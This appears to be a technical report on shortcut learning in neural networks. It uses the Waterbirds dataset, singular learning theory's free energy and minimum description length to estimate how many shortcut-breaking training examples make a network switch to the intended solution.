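# How many shortcut-breaking examples make a network abandon a shortcut: predictions from loss and complexity gaps

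## What is a shortcut, and which training examples count against it?

A shortcut is a simple rule that predicts the label on most training examples but fails when an incidental correlation breaks. Neural networks often learn such rules. Most photographs of cows include grass, for example, so a network can do well at recognising cows by detecting grass. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes networks that fail on a cow standing on a beach. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng et al., 2024) lists other names for much the same problem, including dataset bias, group robustness and simplicity bias.

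The training data often contains a few exceptions, such as a cow on sand. One or two probably won't change much. With enough of them, though, detecting grass becomes a poor way to fit the data, and training may produce a network that responds to the animal instead. Two theories help predict how many are enough. Singular learning theory relates how well a model fits its data to how complex the model is, and the minimum description length principle treats learning as data compression. Both imply that the more complex rule is favored once it reduces total prediction error by more than the penalty for its extra complexity. If that is right, the switch should happen at a definite number of exceptions.

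### The waterbirds example

The standard example comes from Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of one collection of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds from another. They labeled seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, "waterbird" and every other species "landbird". In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on a water background and 95% of the landbirds on a land background. The remaining 5% of each appear on the opposite background.

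The Waterbirds dataset has four groups, one for each combination of label and background. The counts below come from *Mind the GAP* (2024). The last column shows the result of predicting "waterbird" whenever the background is water, regardless of the bird.

| Group | Training images | Test images | Background rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 | right |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 | wrong |
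| Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 | wrong |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 | right |

The background rule is the shortcut. It classifies 4,555 of the 4,795 training images correctly (95%). The intended solution is the rule the designer wants, which here classifies images by the bird. It is correct on all four groups and usually more complex than the shortcut, since telling a gull from a crow is harder than telling sea from forest.

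A shortcut-breaking example is a training example on which the shortcut gives the wrong label and the intended solution the right one. Waterbirds has 240 of these, the 184 landbirds on water plus the 56 waterbirds on land. Together they make up the minority group. (Papers on the dataset, such as *Just Train Twice* (2021), usually speak of two minority groups, one for each label. For counting evidence against the shortcut it is simpler to pool them.)

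Both parts of that definition matter. Suppose somebody mislabels a crow in a forest as a waterbird. The background rule and the intended solution both disagree with the label, so the image isn't evidence for one over the other. Such errors are a practical concern, since *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) includes results on a version of Waterbirds with corrected labels. In a group of 56, five wrong labels would be about 9% of the group.

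Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons without any shortcut-breaking examples. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learned to classify by position. Most people would call shape the intended solution, but shape and position fit every training image equally well, so the data gave no reason to prefer either. The network still did well on new images with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the experimenters moved the objects. Unlike an ordinary overfitted rule, which fails on any new data, a shortcut keeps working on new data from the same source.

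### Why average accuracy is the wrong measure

In a dataset of 10,000 images where the shortcut is wrong on 1%, a network that uses only the shortcut scores 99% on average but 0% on the 100 images in the minority group. A second network has learned the intended solution a little imperfectly and gets 98% right in every group. Anyone who chooses between the two by average accuracy will pick the network that uses only the shortcut.

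Worst-group accuracy avoids this. It is the test accuracy on whichever group the model handles worst:

$$\text{worst-group accuracy}(h) = \min_{g} \; \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{i \in g} \mathbb{1}[h(x_i) = y_i]$$

Here $h$ is the model, $n_g$ is the number of test images in group $g$, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the model's answer matches the label and 0 otherwise. For the two networks above, worst-group accuracy is 0% and 98%. The minimum runs over the separate groups, so a Waterbirds model that does well on landbirds over water but badly on waterbirds over land still gets a low score.

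In the Waterbirds test set, Sagawa and colleagues split each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds. Had they kept the training proportions, only about 64 of the 5,794 test images would have shown a waterbird on land, and a single image would have changed that group's accuracy by more than 1.5 percentage points. The background rule gets exactly half of the balanced test images right. But when Sagawa and colleagues report average test accuracy, they weight each group by its share of the training data, which raises the rule's average to 95%. Published averages of 95% and above therefore give little evidence about whether a network has dropped the shortcut.

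Accuracy on the training images can't replace accuracy on new images as a test, because a large network can fit the exceptions to a shortcut one by one. In the 2019 experiments, a network with standard training classified every training image correctly in all four groups, but its test accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst group. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) also reports that networks often reached perfect accuracy on minority examples in training but did poorly on new ones.

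A network that relied only on the background would score 0% on its worst group, and one that identified the birds perfectly would score 100%. This network's 60.0% falls in between. Because a network can abandon a shortcut only partly, anyone who reports a threshold has to say what level of worst-group accuracy counts as crossing it.

### What a wrong answer costs

Accuracy is how people judge a network afterwards. Training itself works on a different quantity, the loss, which it reduces by adjusting the network's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour). For classification the usual choice is cross-entropy loss. The network gives each possible label a probability, and the loss on one example is

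$$\ell = -\ln p(y \mid x)$$

where $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the network gave to the correct label $y$ for the input $x$. With the natural logarithm the unit is the nat. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, use the same quantity with a base-2 logarithm, which makes it the number of bits needed to transmit the label to somebody who already has the model and the image. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

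If the network gives the correct label a probability of 99%, the loss is $-\ln 0.99$, or about 0.010 nats. If it gives the wrong label 99%, the correct label gets 1% and the loss is $-\ln 0.01$, or about 4.6 nats. An even guess between the two labels has a loss of 0.69 nats. One confident mistake therefore adds about as much loss as 460 confident correct answers.

If the shortcut and the intended solution each predict with 99% confidence, both are right on a waterbird over water and both have a loss of 0.010 nats, so that image gives no reason to prefer either rule. On a waterbird over land, the shortcut is wrong and its loss is 4.6 nats, while the intended solution's loss is still 0.010. All the evidence against the shortcut comes from images like this one, where the background doesn't match the bird.

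That is slightly too simple, because a network can adjust its confidence. A rule that is right 95% of the time, as the background rule is on Waterbirds, has the lowest average loss at 95% confidence. Its loss on each mistake is then about 3.0 nats, instead of 4.6 at 99% confidence. But its loss on each correct answer is 0.051 nats, about 0.04 more than that of an intended solution at 99%. Over the 4,555 majority images, this difference adds up to about a fifth of the shortcut's total disadvantage. The 240 shortcut-breaking examples account for the rest, and they also cause the extra loss on the majority images, because without them the shortcut could be more confident.

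Average training loss, like average accuracy, gives little weight to a group with few images. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) gives this as the reason that standard training, which minimises average loss, does well overall but badly on minorities. Standard training may still drop a shortcut, because the minority's weight grows with the number of shortcut-breaking examples.

### Three ways to vary the evidence

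Finding the threshold by experiment requires training networks on different numbers of shortcut-breaking examples. There are three ways to change that number, and each produces a different dataset. Suppose we want to double the 240 such examples in Waterbirds.

| Design | Majority | Minority | Total | Minority fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | 4,555 | 240 | 4,795 | 5.0% |
| Enlarge the dataset at a fixed minority fraction | 9,110 | 480 | 9,590 | 5.0% |
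| Add minority examples to a fixed majority | 4,555 | 480 | 5,035 | 9.5% |
| Replace majority examples at a fixed total | 4,315 | 480 | 4,795 | 10.0% |

Enlarging the dataset suits the compression argument best. Marty and colleagues hold the mixture of data sources fixed and predict a shift from the shortcut to a more robust rule as the number of examples grows. Adding minority examples is closer to what a developer does after noticing a failure and collecting more images of the failing kind. Replacing majority examples with minority ones keeps the dataset size constant. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) do this with synthetic data in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*. They fix the total at 3,000 examples and vary the fraction in the majority. A 90% majority leaves 300 shortcut-breaking examples, and an even split leaves 1,500.

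The three need not give the same threshold. One reason is that a group's accuracy can depend on the rest of the data as well as on its own examples. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, model the expected loss on a group $g$ as

$$r(n_g, n) = \sigma_g^2\, n_g^{-p} + \tau_g^2\, n^{-q} + \delta_g$$

where $n_g$ is the number of training examples from that group and $n$ is the total. The exponents $p$ and $q$ are positive, $\sigma_g$ and $\tau_g$ set how much the two kinds of data matter, and $\delta_g$ is a floor that more data cannot lower. Going from 240 to 480 minority images shrinks the first term by the same factor in all three designs. The second term shrinks too if the whole dataset doubles, hardly moves if the total rises by 5%, and stays put if the total is fixed. On this model, then, 480 shortcut-breaking examples do the most good when 4,555 extra majority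 images come with them.

Extra majority images may help a network learn what birds look like, but they could also strengthen its reliance on the shortcut, because the shortcut works on them. Rolf and colleagues' formula can't settle which effect is larger, because it describes a smooth decline and has no term for a network that changes from one rule to another. Experiments that replace minority examples with majority ones can't settle it alone either. In the 2020 paper's synthetic data, worst-group error rose with the majority fraction, but the total was fixed, so each extra majority example displaced a minority one. The rise could come from the additions, the removals or both.

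Enlarging the dataset is useless when the minority fraction is zero. A million more photographs of cows on grass contain no cow on sand. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, prove a related result for a simplified linear model with data from several sources, or "environments". If the incidental feature has the same relation to the label in every environment, no amount of data identifies the features that hold up across all of them. When the relation varies in enough directions, the sample needed from each environment is inversely proportional to the square of the variation, so halving the variation quadruples the data needed. Their setting differs somewhat from Waterbirds because their methods use information about which environment each example came from, which ordinary training lacks. Still, the result shows that the amount of data and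 its variety are separate, so a threshold stated only as a total number of examples leaves out variety.

So a claim that a network "needs 300 shortcut-breaking examples" is incomplete unless the design is also given. Once the design and the required worst-group accuracy are fixed, the question is whether anyone can compute, before training, how many shortcut-breaking examples will make the network abandon the shortcut.

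## Why does a simple solution win on little data and lose on more?

Such a calculation must measure fit and complexity in the same unit, so that a gain in one can be weighed against a loss in the other. Bayesian statistics does this by expressing both as probabilities.

A Bayesian learner doesn't pick one setting of the network's parameters. It begins with a prior $\varphi(w)$, a probability distribution over every possible setting $w$, and reweights each setting by how well it predicts the training labels. The reweighted distribution is the posterior:

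$$p(w \mid D_n) = \frac{e^{-nL_n(w)}\,\varphi(w)}{Z_n}$$

Here $D_n$ is a training set of $n$ examples and $L_n(w)$ is the average loss on them in nats. The total loss is $nL_n(w)$, and $e^{-nL_n(w)}$ is the probability that the setting $w$ assigns to all the correct labels together. $Z_n$ is the constant that makes the posterior add up to 1.

A network can implement "water means waterbird" in countless slightly different ways, so comparing one setting with another makes little sense. The useful comparison is between two regions of parameter space, one holding the settings that implement the shortcut and the other those that implement the intended solution. A region's share of the posterior is the integral of the formula above over that region. Leave out $Z_n$, which is the same for both, take the negative logarithm, and the result is the region's free energy:

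$$F_n(\mathcal{W}) = -\ln \int_{\mathcal{W}} e^{-nL_n(w)}\,\varphi(w)\,dw$$

A region with lower free energy has more posterior mass. A region whose free energy is 1 nat lower than another's has about 2.7 times the mass, and one whose free energy is 5 nats lower has about 148 times the mass.

The simple solution starts with an advantage because more parameter settings implement it, but its extra loss accumulates with every training example. Suppose the shortcut's region takes up a hundredth of the prior and the intended solution's region a millionth, with a loss per example of 0.20 nats everywhere in the first and 0.05 everywhere in the second. Before any data, the shortcut is ahead by 10,000 to 1, or 9.2 nats. Each example cuts that lead by 0.15 nats, so the two are about level after 61 examples, and the intended solution is ahead by more than 300 to 1 after 100.

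*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) splits free energy into two terms that trade off against each other. The first is the expected total training loss under the posterior. The second is the divergence of the posterior from the prior, which measures how far the learner has narrowed its options. Narrowing them to a hundredth of the prior gives a divergence of 4.6 nats, and narrowing them to a millionth gives 13.8.

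### How complexity enters as a shrinking volume

In the example, the loss was the same throughout each region. In a real network, the loss rises as the parameters move away from the region's best setting, $w^*$. A setting whose average loss is $\varepsilon$ higher than at $w^*$ has its weight multiplied by $e^{-n\varepsilon}$. With 100 examples, an excess of 0.01 nats cuts the weight by a factor of 2.7. With 10,000 examples, the same excess cuts it by a factor of $e^{100}$, which effectively removes the setting. Only settings with a loss within about $1/n$ of the best still contribute much to the region's total weight, so the volume they occupy shrinks as $n$ grows.

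How fast it shrinks is the measure of complexity. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) gives the volume of settings within $\varepsilon$ of the best loss, for small $\varepsilon$, as

$$V(\varepsilon) \propto \varepsilon^{\lambda}\,(-\ln \varepsilon)^{m-1}$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient. The whole number $m$, called the multiplicity, is a finer correction. It often equals 1, and then halving the tolerance divides the volume by $2^\lambda$. A few simple shapes show what $\lambda$ depends on.

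| Excess loss near the best setting | Volume within $\varepsilon$ grows as | $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|
| $w_1^2 + \dots + w_d^2$ (a bowl in $d$ parameters) | $\varepsilon^{d/2}$ | $d/2$ |
| $w_1^2$, with a second parameter that has no effect | $\varepsilon^{1/2}$ | $1/2$ |
| $w_1^4$ (a flatter bowl) | $\varepsilon^{1/4}$ | $1/4$ |
| $w_1^2 w_2^2$ (two crossing valleys) | $\varepsilon^{1/2}\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ | $1/2$, with $m = 2$ |

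Classical statistics mostly deals with "regular" models, where the loss is shaped like a bowl around its best point. Every parameter in such a model needs a definite value and adds ½ to the complexity $\lambda$, so $\lambda$ is half the number of parameters. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) points out that most machine-learning models are singular, meaning that at some settings, certain small changes to the parameters leave the predictions unchanged to first order. A parameter with no effect adds nothing to $\lambda$. Two regions of the same network can therefore differ in $\lambda$, which makes a trade between loss and complexity possible within a single model.

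The learning coefficient is a property of an implementation, though, not of the rule it implements. *Programs as Singularities* (Murfet and Troiani, 2026) shows that two programs with identical outputs can have different local geometry, so the posterior can weight them differently. For instance, a program with built-in error correction tolerates many small changes to its code, which puts an upper bound on its learning coefficient. We therefore have to specify how the network computes the background rule before we can talk about its complexity.

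Put $\varepsilon = 1/n$ into the volume formula and take the negative logarithm. With $m = 1$, the volume contributes $\lambda \ln n$ to the free energy. Sumio Watanabe, who founded singular learning theory, proved the full version:

$$F_n(\mathcal{W}) = nL_n(w^*) + \lambda \ln n - (m-1)\ln\ln n + O_p(1)$$

The last term stands for everything that stays bounded as $n$ grows, including the effect of the prior.

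The first term grows in proportion to $n$ and the second only in proportion to $\log n$, so any lasting difference in loss eventually outweighs any difference in complexity. When two solutions fit equally well, more data increasingly favors the simpler one. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that the share of the posterior near the solutions with the smallest $\lambda$ keeps growing. If two perfect solutions differ in $\lambda$ by 1, the odds in favor of the simpler one grow in proportion to $n$.

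### Where the two free energies cross

Now give the shortcut a loss $L_s$ and a complexity $\lambda_s$, and the intended solution a lower loss $L_i$ and a higher complexity $\lambda_i$. Keep only the two leading terms and set the free energies equal:

$$nL_s + \lambda_s \ln n = nL_i + \lambda_i \ln n$$

Write the loss gap as $\Delta L = L_s - L_i$ and the complexity gap as $\Delta\lambda = \lambda_i - \lambda_s$. Rearranging gives

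$$\frac{n}{\ln n} = \frac{\Delta\lambda}{\Delta L}$$

The solution is the critical sample size, the total number of training examples at which the two regions have equal free energy. (The loss gap is an average over all the data, so it depends on the fraction of shortcut-breaking examples.)

This equation has no elementary closed-form solution, but it can be solved numerically by repeated substitution. For a complexity gap of 5 and a loss gap of 0.1 nats, the ratio is 50. Each step computes $50 \ln n$ and uses the result as the next value of $n$. Starting from 100, the values are 230, 272, 280, 282 and 282, so the crossover is near 282 examples. The equation has a second solution just above $n = 1$, but the formula doesn't apply there because it assumes large $n$.

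In this example, doubling the complexity gap moves the crossover from 282 to 647, a factor of 2.3. Halving the loss gap has the same effect, because the crossover depends only on the ratio of the two gaps. An error in measuring either gap therefore leads to a somewhat larger error in the predicted crossover.

In a small problem, the change from one region to the other is gradual. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) describes the posterior at such a transition as a mixture of two regions with about half the mass in each. To go from 10% of the mass to 90%, the intended solution has to gain 4.4 nats on the shortcut. In the example, this happens as the dataset grows from about 255 examples to about 309. With the same loss gap and a complexity gap of 150, the crossover comes near 14,358 examples and the change takes only about 49. A large complexity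 gap therefore makes the change abrupt relative to the size of the dataset.

### The same trade in bits

The minimum description length principle gives a similar result through data compression. *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) gives the quantity to minimise as the number of bits needed to describe a theory plus the number needed to describe the data with the theory's help. For a classifier, imagine a sender who knows the labels and a receiver who has only the images. The sender transmits a rule, then any corrections the receiver needs to recover the labels. A simple rule takes few bits to send but leaves many labels to correct.

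In the plainest version, the cost of the rule is a fixed number of bits. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) imagines a numbered list of functions, where an early entry has a short code such as "function 23" and a late one a long code such as "function 4341134". The code is the same length whether ten labels follow or ten million. If the intended solution costs $\Delta K$ more bits than the shortcut and saves $\Delta L$ bits per label, the crossover is simply

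$$n = \frac{\Delta K}{\Delta L}$$

If the more complex solution needs 100 extra bits and saves 0.15 bits per label, the critical sample size is about 667 labels. The formula no longer contains a logarithm, so doubling the complexity gap exactly doubles the critical sample size.

The logarithm returns because a network's parameters are real numbers, and the sender must decide how many digits of each to transmit. More data justifies more digits. In a bowl-shaped region the data pins each parameter down to a width that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so each parameter is worth about $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 n$ bits, which is 3.3 bits for 100 examples and 6.6 for 10,000. A parameter that has no effect needs no digits at all. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) extends this to singular models. The cost of naming a model there is the logarithm of the total volume of parameter space divided by the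 volume of nearly-as-good settings. With this cost, some two-part code exceeds the length of a code based on the true data distribution by only

$$R_n = \lambda \ln n - (m-1)\ln\ln n + O(1)$$

These are the same complexity terms as in the free energy. However, the theorem assumes that the model can represent the true distribution exactly, and a shortcut by definition doesn't represent it exactly. For the shortcut's region, the argument has to use the local form of Watanabe's formula, which has its own technical conditions.

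The two versions are hard to tell apart over a narrow range of dataset sizes. A complexity gap of 1.5 gives a penalty of 13.8 bits at 600 examples and 15.3 at 1,200, since each doubling of $n$ adds 1.5 bits. An experimenter who fitted a fixed penalty over that range would hardly notice the difference. At 600,000 examples the penalty is 28.8 bits, so a fixed prediction of 13.8 would be too low by about half.

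### A test in a network with known complexity

Testing the formula properly requires knowing both gaps beforehand, and for most networks nobody can derive $\lambda$. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, found a case where it is possible. Their network is an autoencoder, whose task is to reproduce its own input. It takes six numbers, squeezes them through two hidden units, and computes

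$$f(x, w) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, $W$ is a table of 2 by 6 weights and $b$ is a list of six biases. In each training example one of the six features has a random size between 0 and 1, and the other five are zero.

Each feature corresponds to one column of $W$, which one can draw as an arrow in the plane. In the best settings that Chen and colleagues found, the arrows point to the corners of a regular polygon. A 5-gon represents five features and ignores the sixth. A 6-gon represents all six, but its arrows are closer together, so the features interfere more. A variant of the 5-gon, the 5⁺-gon, always outputs the same small guess for the sixth feature.

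| Solution | $\lambda$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5-gon | 7 | 0.06874 |
| 5⁺-gon | 8.5 | 0.06180 |
| 6-gon | 8.5 | 0.04819 |

Each coefficient is half the number of parameter directions that raise the loss. The network has 18 parameters. Rotating the whole 6-gon doesn't change the loss, so 17 directions raise it and the coefficient is 8.5. In the 5-gon, the sixth arrow and its bias can also move within limits without changing the loss. That frees three more directions, which leaves 14 and a coefficient of 7. The 5⁺-gon has the same coefficient as the 6-gon but reduces the loss by much less, so by this count it should never be the best of the three.

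The 5-gon resembles a shortcut because it handles five-sixths of the data well and fails on the rest. But the 6-gon isn't quite an intended solution like the one in Waterbirds. Its average error on the first five features is 0.048, compared with 0.016 for the 5-gon. It makes up for this on the sixth feature, where its error is 0.048 and the 5-gon's is 0.333.

For the change from 5-gon to 6-gon the complexity gap is 1.5 and the loss gap is 0.02055, a ratio of 73. Repeated substitution gives a crossover at 445 examples. Chen and colleagues add a constant for the prior. They use a standard normal prior, which makes large parameters less probable, and the 6-gon has longer arrows and larger biases. Half the squared length of the parameter vector is 6.378 for the 6-gon and at least 3.624 for the 5-gon. The condition becomes

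$$0.02055\,n = 1.5 \ln n + 2.7535$$

and its solution is 601. The leading terms alone fall short of that by 26%.

To find the actual crossover, they drew parameter settings from the posterior with a standard algorithm, the No-U-Turn sampler. For each value of $n$, they generated 10 datasets and ran six chains on each, keeping 3,000 settings per dataset. They sorted the settings by the number of corners their arrows formed and the number of positive biases, and spot-checked the clusters by eye. The most common solution changed from the 5-gon to the 6-gon between 600 and 700 examples. The predicted crossover of 601 was calculated entirely from theory, with nothing fitted to the samples, so this is a much stricter test than a correlation found afterwards.

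Even so, the match may be this close partly by luck. A set of 600 inputs contains about 100 with the sixth feature, give or take 9. Replacing an input of another kind with one of these shifts the balance by about 0.32 nats, so an ordinary fluctuation of 9 shifts it by 2.9. Near the crossover, each added example shifts the balance by only 0.018 nats on average, so the crossover in a single dataset could easily come 160 examples early or late. Averaging over 10 datasets reduces that variation but doesn't remove it.

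The treatment of the loss raises a more serious doubt. Chen and colleagues define the model's likelihood as

$$p(x \mid w) \propto \exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x - f(x,w)\rVert^2\right)$$

which makes the loss in nats half the squared error. The losses in the table are whole squared errors, and so is the gap in the calculation that gives 601. According to the paper's appendix on sampling, the sampler used the likelihood with the half in it. Keeping the half throughout changes the predictions considerably.

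| Calculation | Predicted crossover |
|---|---|
| Whole squared error, leading terms only | 445 |
| Whole squared error, with the prior's constant | 601 |
| Half squared error, leading terms only | 1,010 |
| Half squared error, with the prior's constant | 1,317 |

If the sampling code left out the factor of one half, as the loss table does, the prediction still agrees with the observed value. If the code followed the written definition, the prediction is about twice the observed value, and the constants missing from the calculation would have to lower the 6-gon's free energy by nearly 6 nats relative to the 5-gon's for the two to match. The published text doesn't show which version the code used. In either case, the samples show a simpler solution giving way to a more complex one as data increases, but the match is weaker evidence for the exact figure of 601 than it appears.

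Smaller versions of the network agree with the theory qualitatively. With four features, the 4-gon has zero loss, so it should dominate at every sample size, and it did. With five, the theory correctly predicted that the samples would change from the 4-gon to the 5-gon, and that a variant of the 4-gon with slightly lower loss and higher complexity would never dominate. The position of that change is a weaker test because the 4-gon sits where several pieces of the loss function meet, and Chen and colleagues list four values of $\lambda$ for it, from 4 to 5.5. With the prior's constant included, the predicted crossover could be at any sample size from about 190 to about 380, depending on which value is used.

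### A formula for large samples, used at finite ones

The formula's main weakness is that Watanabe proved it for $n$ growing without limit, while a crossover happens at a finite $n$, where terms that are negligible in the limit may not be negligible. In the toy autoencoder, one extra nat in the constant moves the crossover by about 55 examples. Chen and colleagues call the constant and lower-order terms "not well-understood" and assume that the prior contributes most. They also warn against reading much into their results below 400 examples, where the posterior spreads out and many samples resemble no known polygon.

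Regular models give some idea of what their constant omits. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) includes an upper bound on the expected complexity cost of a regular model with $d$ parameters and true setting $w_0$:

$$\ln\frac{1}{\varphi(w_0)} + \frac{d}{2}\ln\frac{n}{2\pi} + \frac{1}{2}\ln\det I(w_0) + o(1)$$

The Fisher information matrix $I(w_0)$ measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction. With a standard normal prior, the factors of $2\pi$ cancel, and the three remaining terms are $\tfrac{d}{2}\ln n$, half the squared length of the parameter vector, and the curvature term. Chen and colleagues' constant includes the squared-length term but not the curvature term.

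Curvature could matter a good deal in a larger network, because its effect adds up over directions. In the example with a complexity gap of 150, suppose the gap comes from 300 extra directions, each with a curvature of 0.1 where the simple formula in effect assumes 1. Each direction then lowers the intended solution's penalty by 1.15 nats, for a total of 345, and the crossover falls from 14,358 to about 10,400. So the "constant" can grow with the complexity gap, even though it doesn't grow with $n$. The crossover condition gives a sensible order of magnitude, but a prediction to within a few percent would need terms that nobody has calculated for a network of practical size.

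There is also little evidence for such crossovers in ordinary networks. *Quenched Ensemble Sampling* (2026) looked for them in the posteriors of several networks trained on real data. Near an abrupt transition, the total loss of sampled parameter settings should cluster around two values instead of one, but the paper found no sign of this in the architectures and tasks it tested. However, it kept each dataset at a fixed size, and the two clusters appear only close to a crossover, so transitions could still occur at other sample sizes. All of these tests concern the Bayesian posterior, but people train networks with gradient descent, which need not follow it.

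## How many shortcut-breaking examples does the formula require?

The crossover condition gives a total number of training examples. To get a number of shortcut-breaking examples from it, we have to write the loss gap in terms of how many of them the dataset contains. Let $m$ be the number of shortcut-breaking examples among $n$ training examples. (Earlier $m$ stood for the multiplicity, which the calculations below set to 1.) If $A(m,n)$ is the shortcut's total loss minus the intended solution's, the two have equal free energy when

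$$A(m,n) = \Delta\lambda \ln n + \Delta c$$

where $\Delta c$ is the difference between their constant terms. The value of $m$ that solves this equation is the critical count.

The counts below are this report's own derivations from the leading terms of Watanabe's published free energy formula, and they leave out $\Delta c$ at first. Most of them use a complexity gap of 50, a value chosen for illustration rather than measured in any network.

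### Two equally confident rules

Suppose the shortcut and the intended solution each give 90% to the label they choose. Their losses differ only on shortcut-breaking examples, where the shortcut gives the correct label 10%. The losses there are 2.30 nats for the shortcut and 0.11 for the intended solution, a difference of $\ln 9$, or 2.20. The total advantage is therefore $2.20\,m$, and the critical count is

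$$m = \frac{\Delta\lambda \ln n}{\ln 9}$$

With a complexity gap of 50, the formula gives about 210 shortcut-breaking examples at $n = 10{,}000$ and 314 at $n = 1{,}000{,}000$. Making the dataset a hundred times larger raises the requirement by only half, because $\ln n$ rises from 9.2 to 13.8. As a share of the data, the requirement falls from 2.1% to 0.03%.

The count also depends on how confident the rules are. If both rules assign 99% probability to their chosen label, each shortcut-breaking example raises the shortcut's loss by $\ln 99$, or 4.60 nats, relative to the other rule's, and 100 such examples are enough at $n = 10{,}000$. A more confident shortcut is easier to displace because each of its mistakes adds more loss.

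At 90% confidence, one extra shortcut-breaking example multiplies the odds in favor of the intended solution by about 9. Two are enough to take its share of the posterior from 10% to 90%, so the predicted switch is practically a step. Lee and colleagues derive a related result for the effect of giving one training example slightly more weight. Near a transition, part of that effect is proportional to

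$$\pi_s\,\pi_i\,(\text{difference in loss on example } a)\,(\text{difference in loss on example } b)$$

where $\pi_s$ and $\pi_i$ are the two solutions' shares of the posterior, $a$ is the example with extra weight and $b$ is the example whose loss we watch. For two shortcut-breaking examples this comes to 1.2 nats per unit of weight when the shares are equal, and 0.05 when one solution holds 99%. For a majority example it is zero. So a new photograph of a waterbird on land should matter most when the network is already close to switching.

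### A shortcut that adjusts its confidence

Training doesn't hold a network at 90% confidence. It pushes the shortcut's confidence towards its accuracy, here $1 - m/n$, and a model whose confidence matches its accuracy is called calibrated. The calibrated shortcut's total loss is $n$ times the binary entropy $H(m/n)$:

$$nH(m/n) = m\ln\frac{n}{m} + (n-m)\ln\frac{n}{n-m} \approx m\left(1 + \ln\frac{n}{m}\right)$$

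The approximation is good when $m$ is much smaller than $n$. If the intended solution has no loss at all, the condition becomes

$$m\left(1 + \ln\frac{n}{m}\right) = \Delta\lambda \ln n$$

The same complexity gap of 50 now requires about 79 shortcut-breaking examples at $n = 10{,}000$, 65 at $n = 1{,}000{,}000$, and 56 at $n = 10^{12}$. The number approaches 50 as $n$ grows. For very large $n$, each shortcut-breaking example adds roughly $\ln n$ to the shortcut's loss, and each unit of learning coefficient adds $\ln n$ to the intended solution's penalty, so one example offsets one unit.

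More majority data raises the threshold when the shortcut's confidence is fixed and lowers it when the shortcut is calibrated. In both cases, the complexity penalty grows by half between 10,000 and 1,000,000 examples, and with fixed confidence, that is the only effect. A calibrated shortcut also becomes more confident as majority examples accumulate, so the loss from each remaining mistake grows by 82%, from 5.8 to 10.6 nats, which more than offsets the larger penalty.

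These answers change somewhat with the fixed penalty that Marty and colleagues use. Suppose this penalty is 664 bits, equal to the free energy penalty at 10,000 examples.

| Confidence | Penalty | Count at 10,000 | Count at 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 90% | grows with $\ln n$ | 210 | 314 |
| Both 90% | fixed | 210 | 210 |
| Calibrated shortcut, perfect intended solution | grows with $\ln n$ | 79 | 65 |
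| Calibrated shortcut, perfect intended solution | fixed | 79 | 42 |

The calibrated case is closer to how networks behave, but its intended solution is unrealistically good. An intended solution that stayed at 99% confidence would have a total loss of about 10,050 nats on a million examples, far more than the calibrated shortcut's 691. This would raise the critical count from 65 to about 1,420.

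An intended solution that makes mistakes does even worse. Suppose the best available bird classifier misidentifies 1% of the birds, perhaps because they are too blurred to recognise. If both rules are calibrated, the loss gap is $H(m/n) - H(0.01)$, which is positive only when the minority fraction is above 1%. Below that, the background rule is simpler and fits the training data better, so adding more data with the same minority fraction only increases its advantage.

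### What each design should show

When the dataset grows at a fixed minority fraction, the loss gap per example stays constant and the ordinary crossover condition applies. For a calibrated shortcut and a 1% minority, the loss gap is $H(0.01)$, or 0.056 nats. Then $n/\ln n$ is about 893 and the crossover comes at about 8,030 examples, of which about 80 break the shortcut. Other fractions give very different totals but similar counts:

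| Minority fraction | Total, both 90% confident | Count | Total, calibrated shortcut | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,745 | 187 | 1,902 | 95 |
| 1% | 22,840 | 228 | 8,030 | 80 |
| 0.1% | 285,900 | 286 | 70,600 | 71 |

For a calibrated shortcut, the total number of examples required varies by a factor of 37, while the number of shortcut-breaking examples varies by only about a third. If the theory is right, a developer can therefore use the number of shortcut-breaking examples as a rule of thumb and mostly ignore the size of the dataset. Experimenters should also fix this number exactly in each run, because it varies under random sampling. A random sample of 8,030 examples from a source with a 1% minority contains about 80 shortcut-breaking examples on average, with a standard deviation of about 9.

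If minority examples are added to a fixed majority of 10,000, the network should switch at 210 minority examples with equal confidence, or at 79 with a calibrated shortcut. Replacing majority examples in a fixed total of 10,000 should give the same counts to the nearest whole number, because changing $n$ by a couple of hundred images hardly changes $\ln n$. If the two designs gave clearly different thresholds, the formula would be missing something, possibly the benefit that Rolf and colleagues attribute to the total amount of data.

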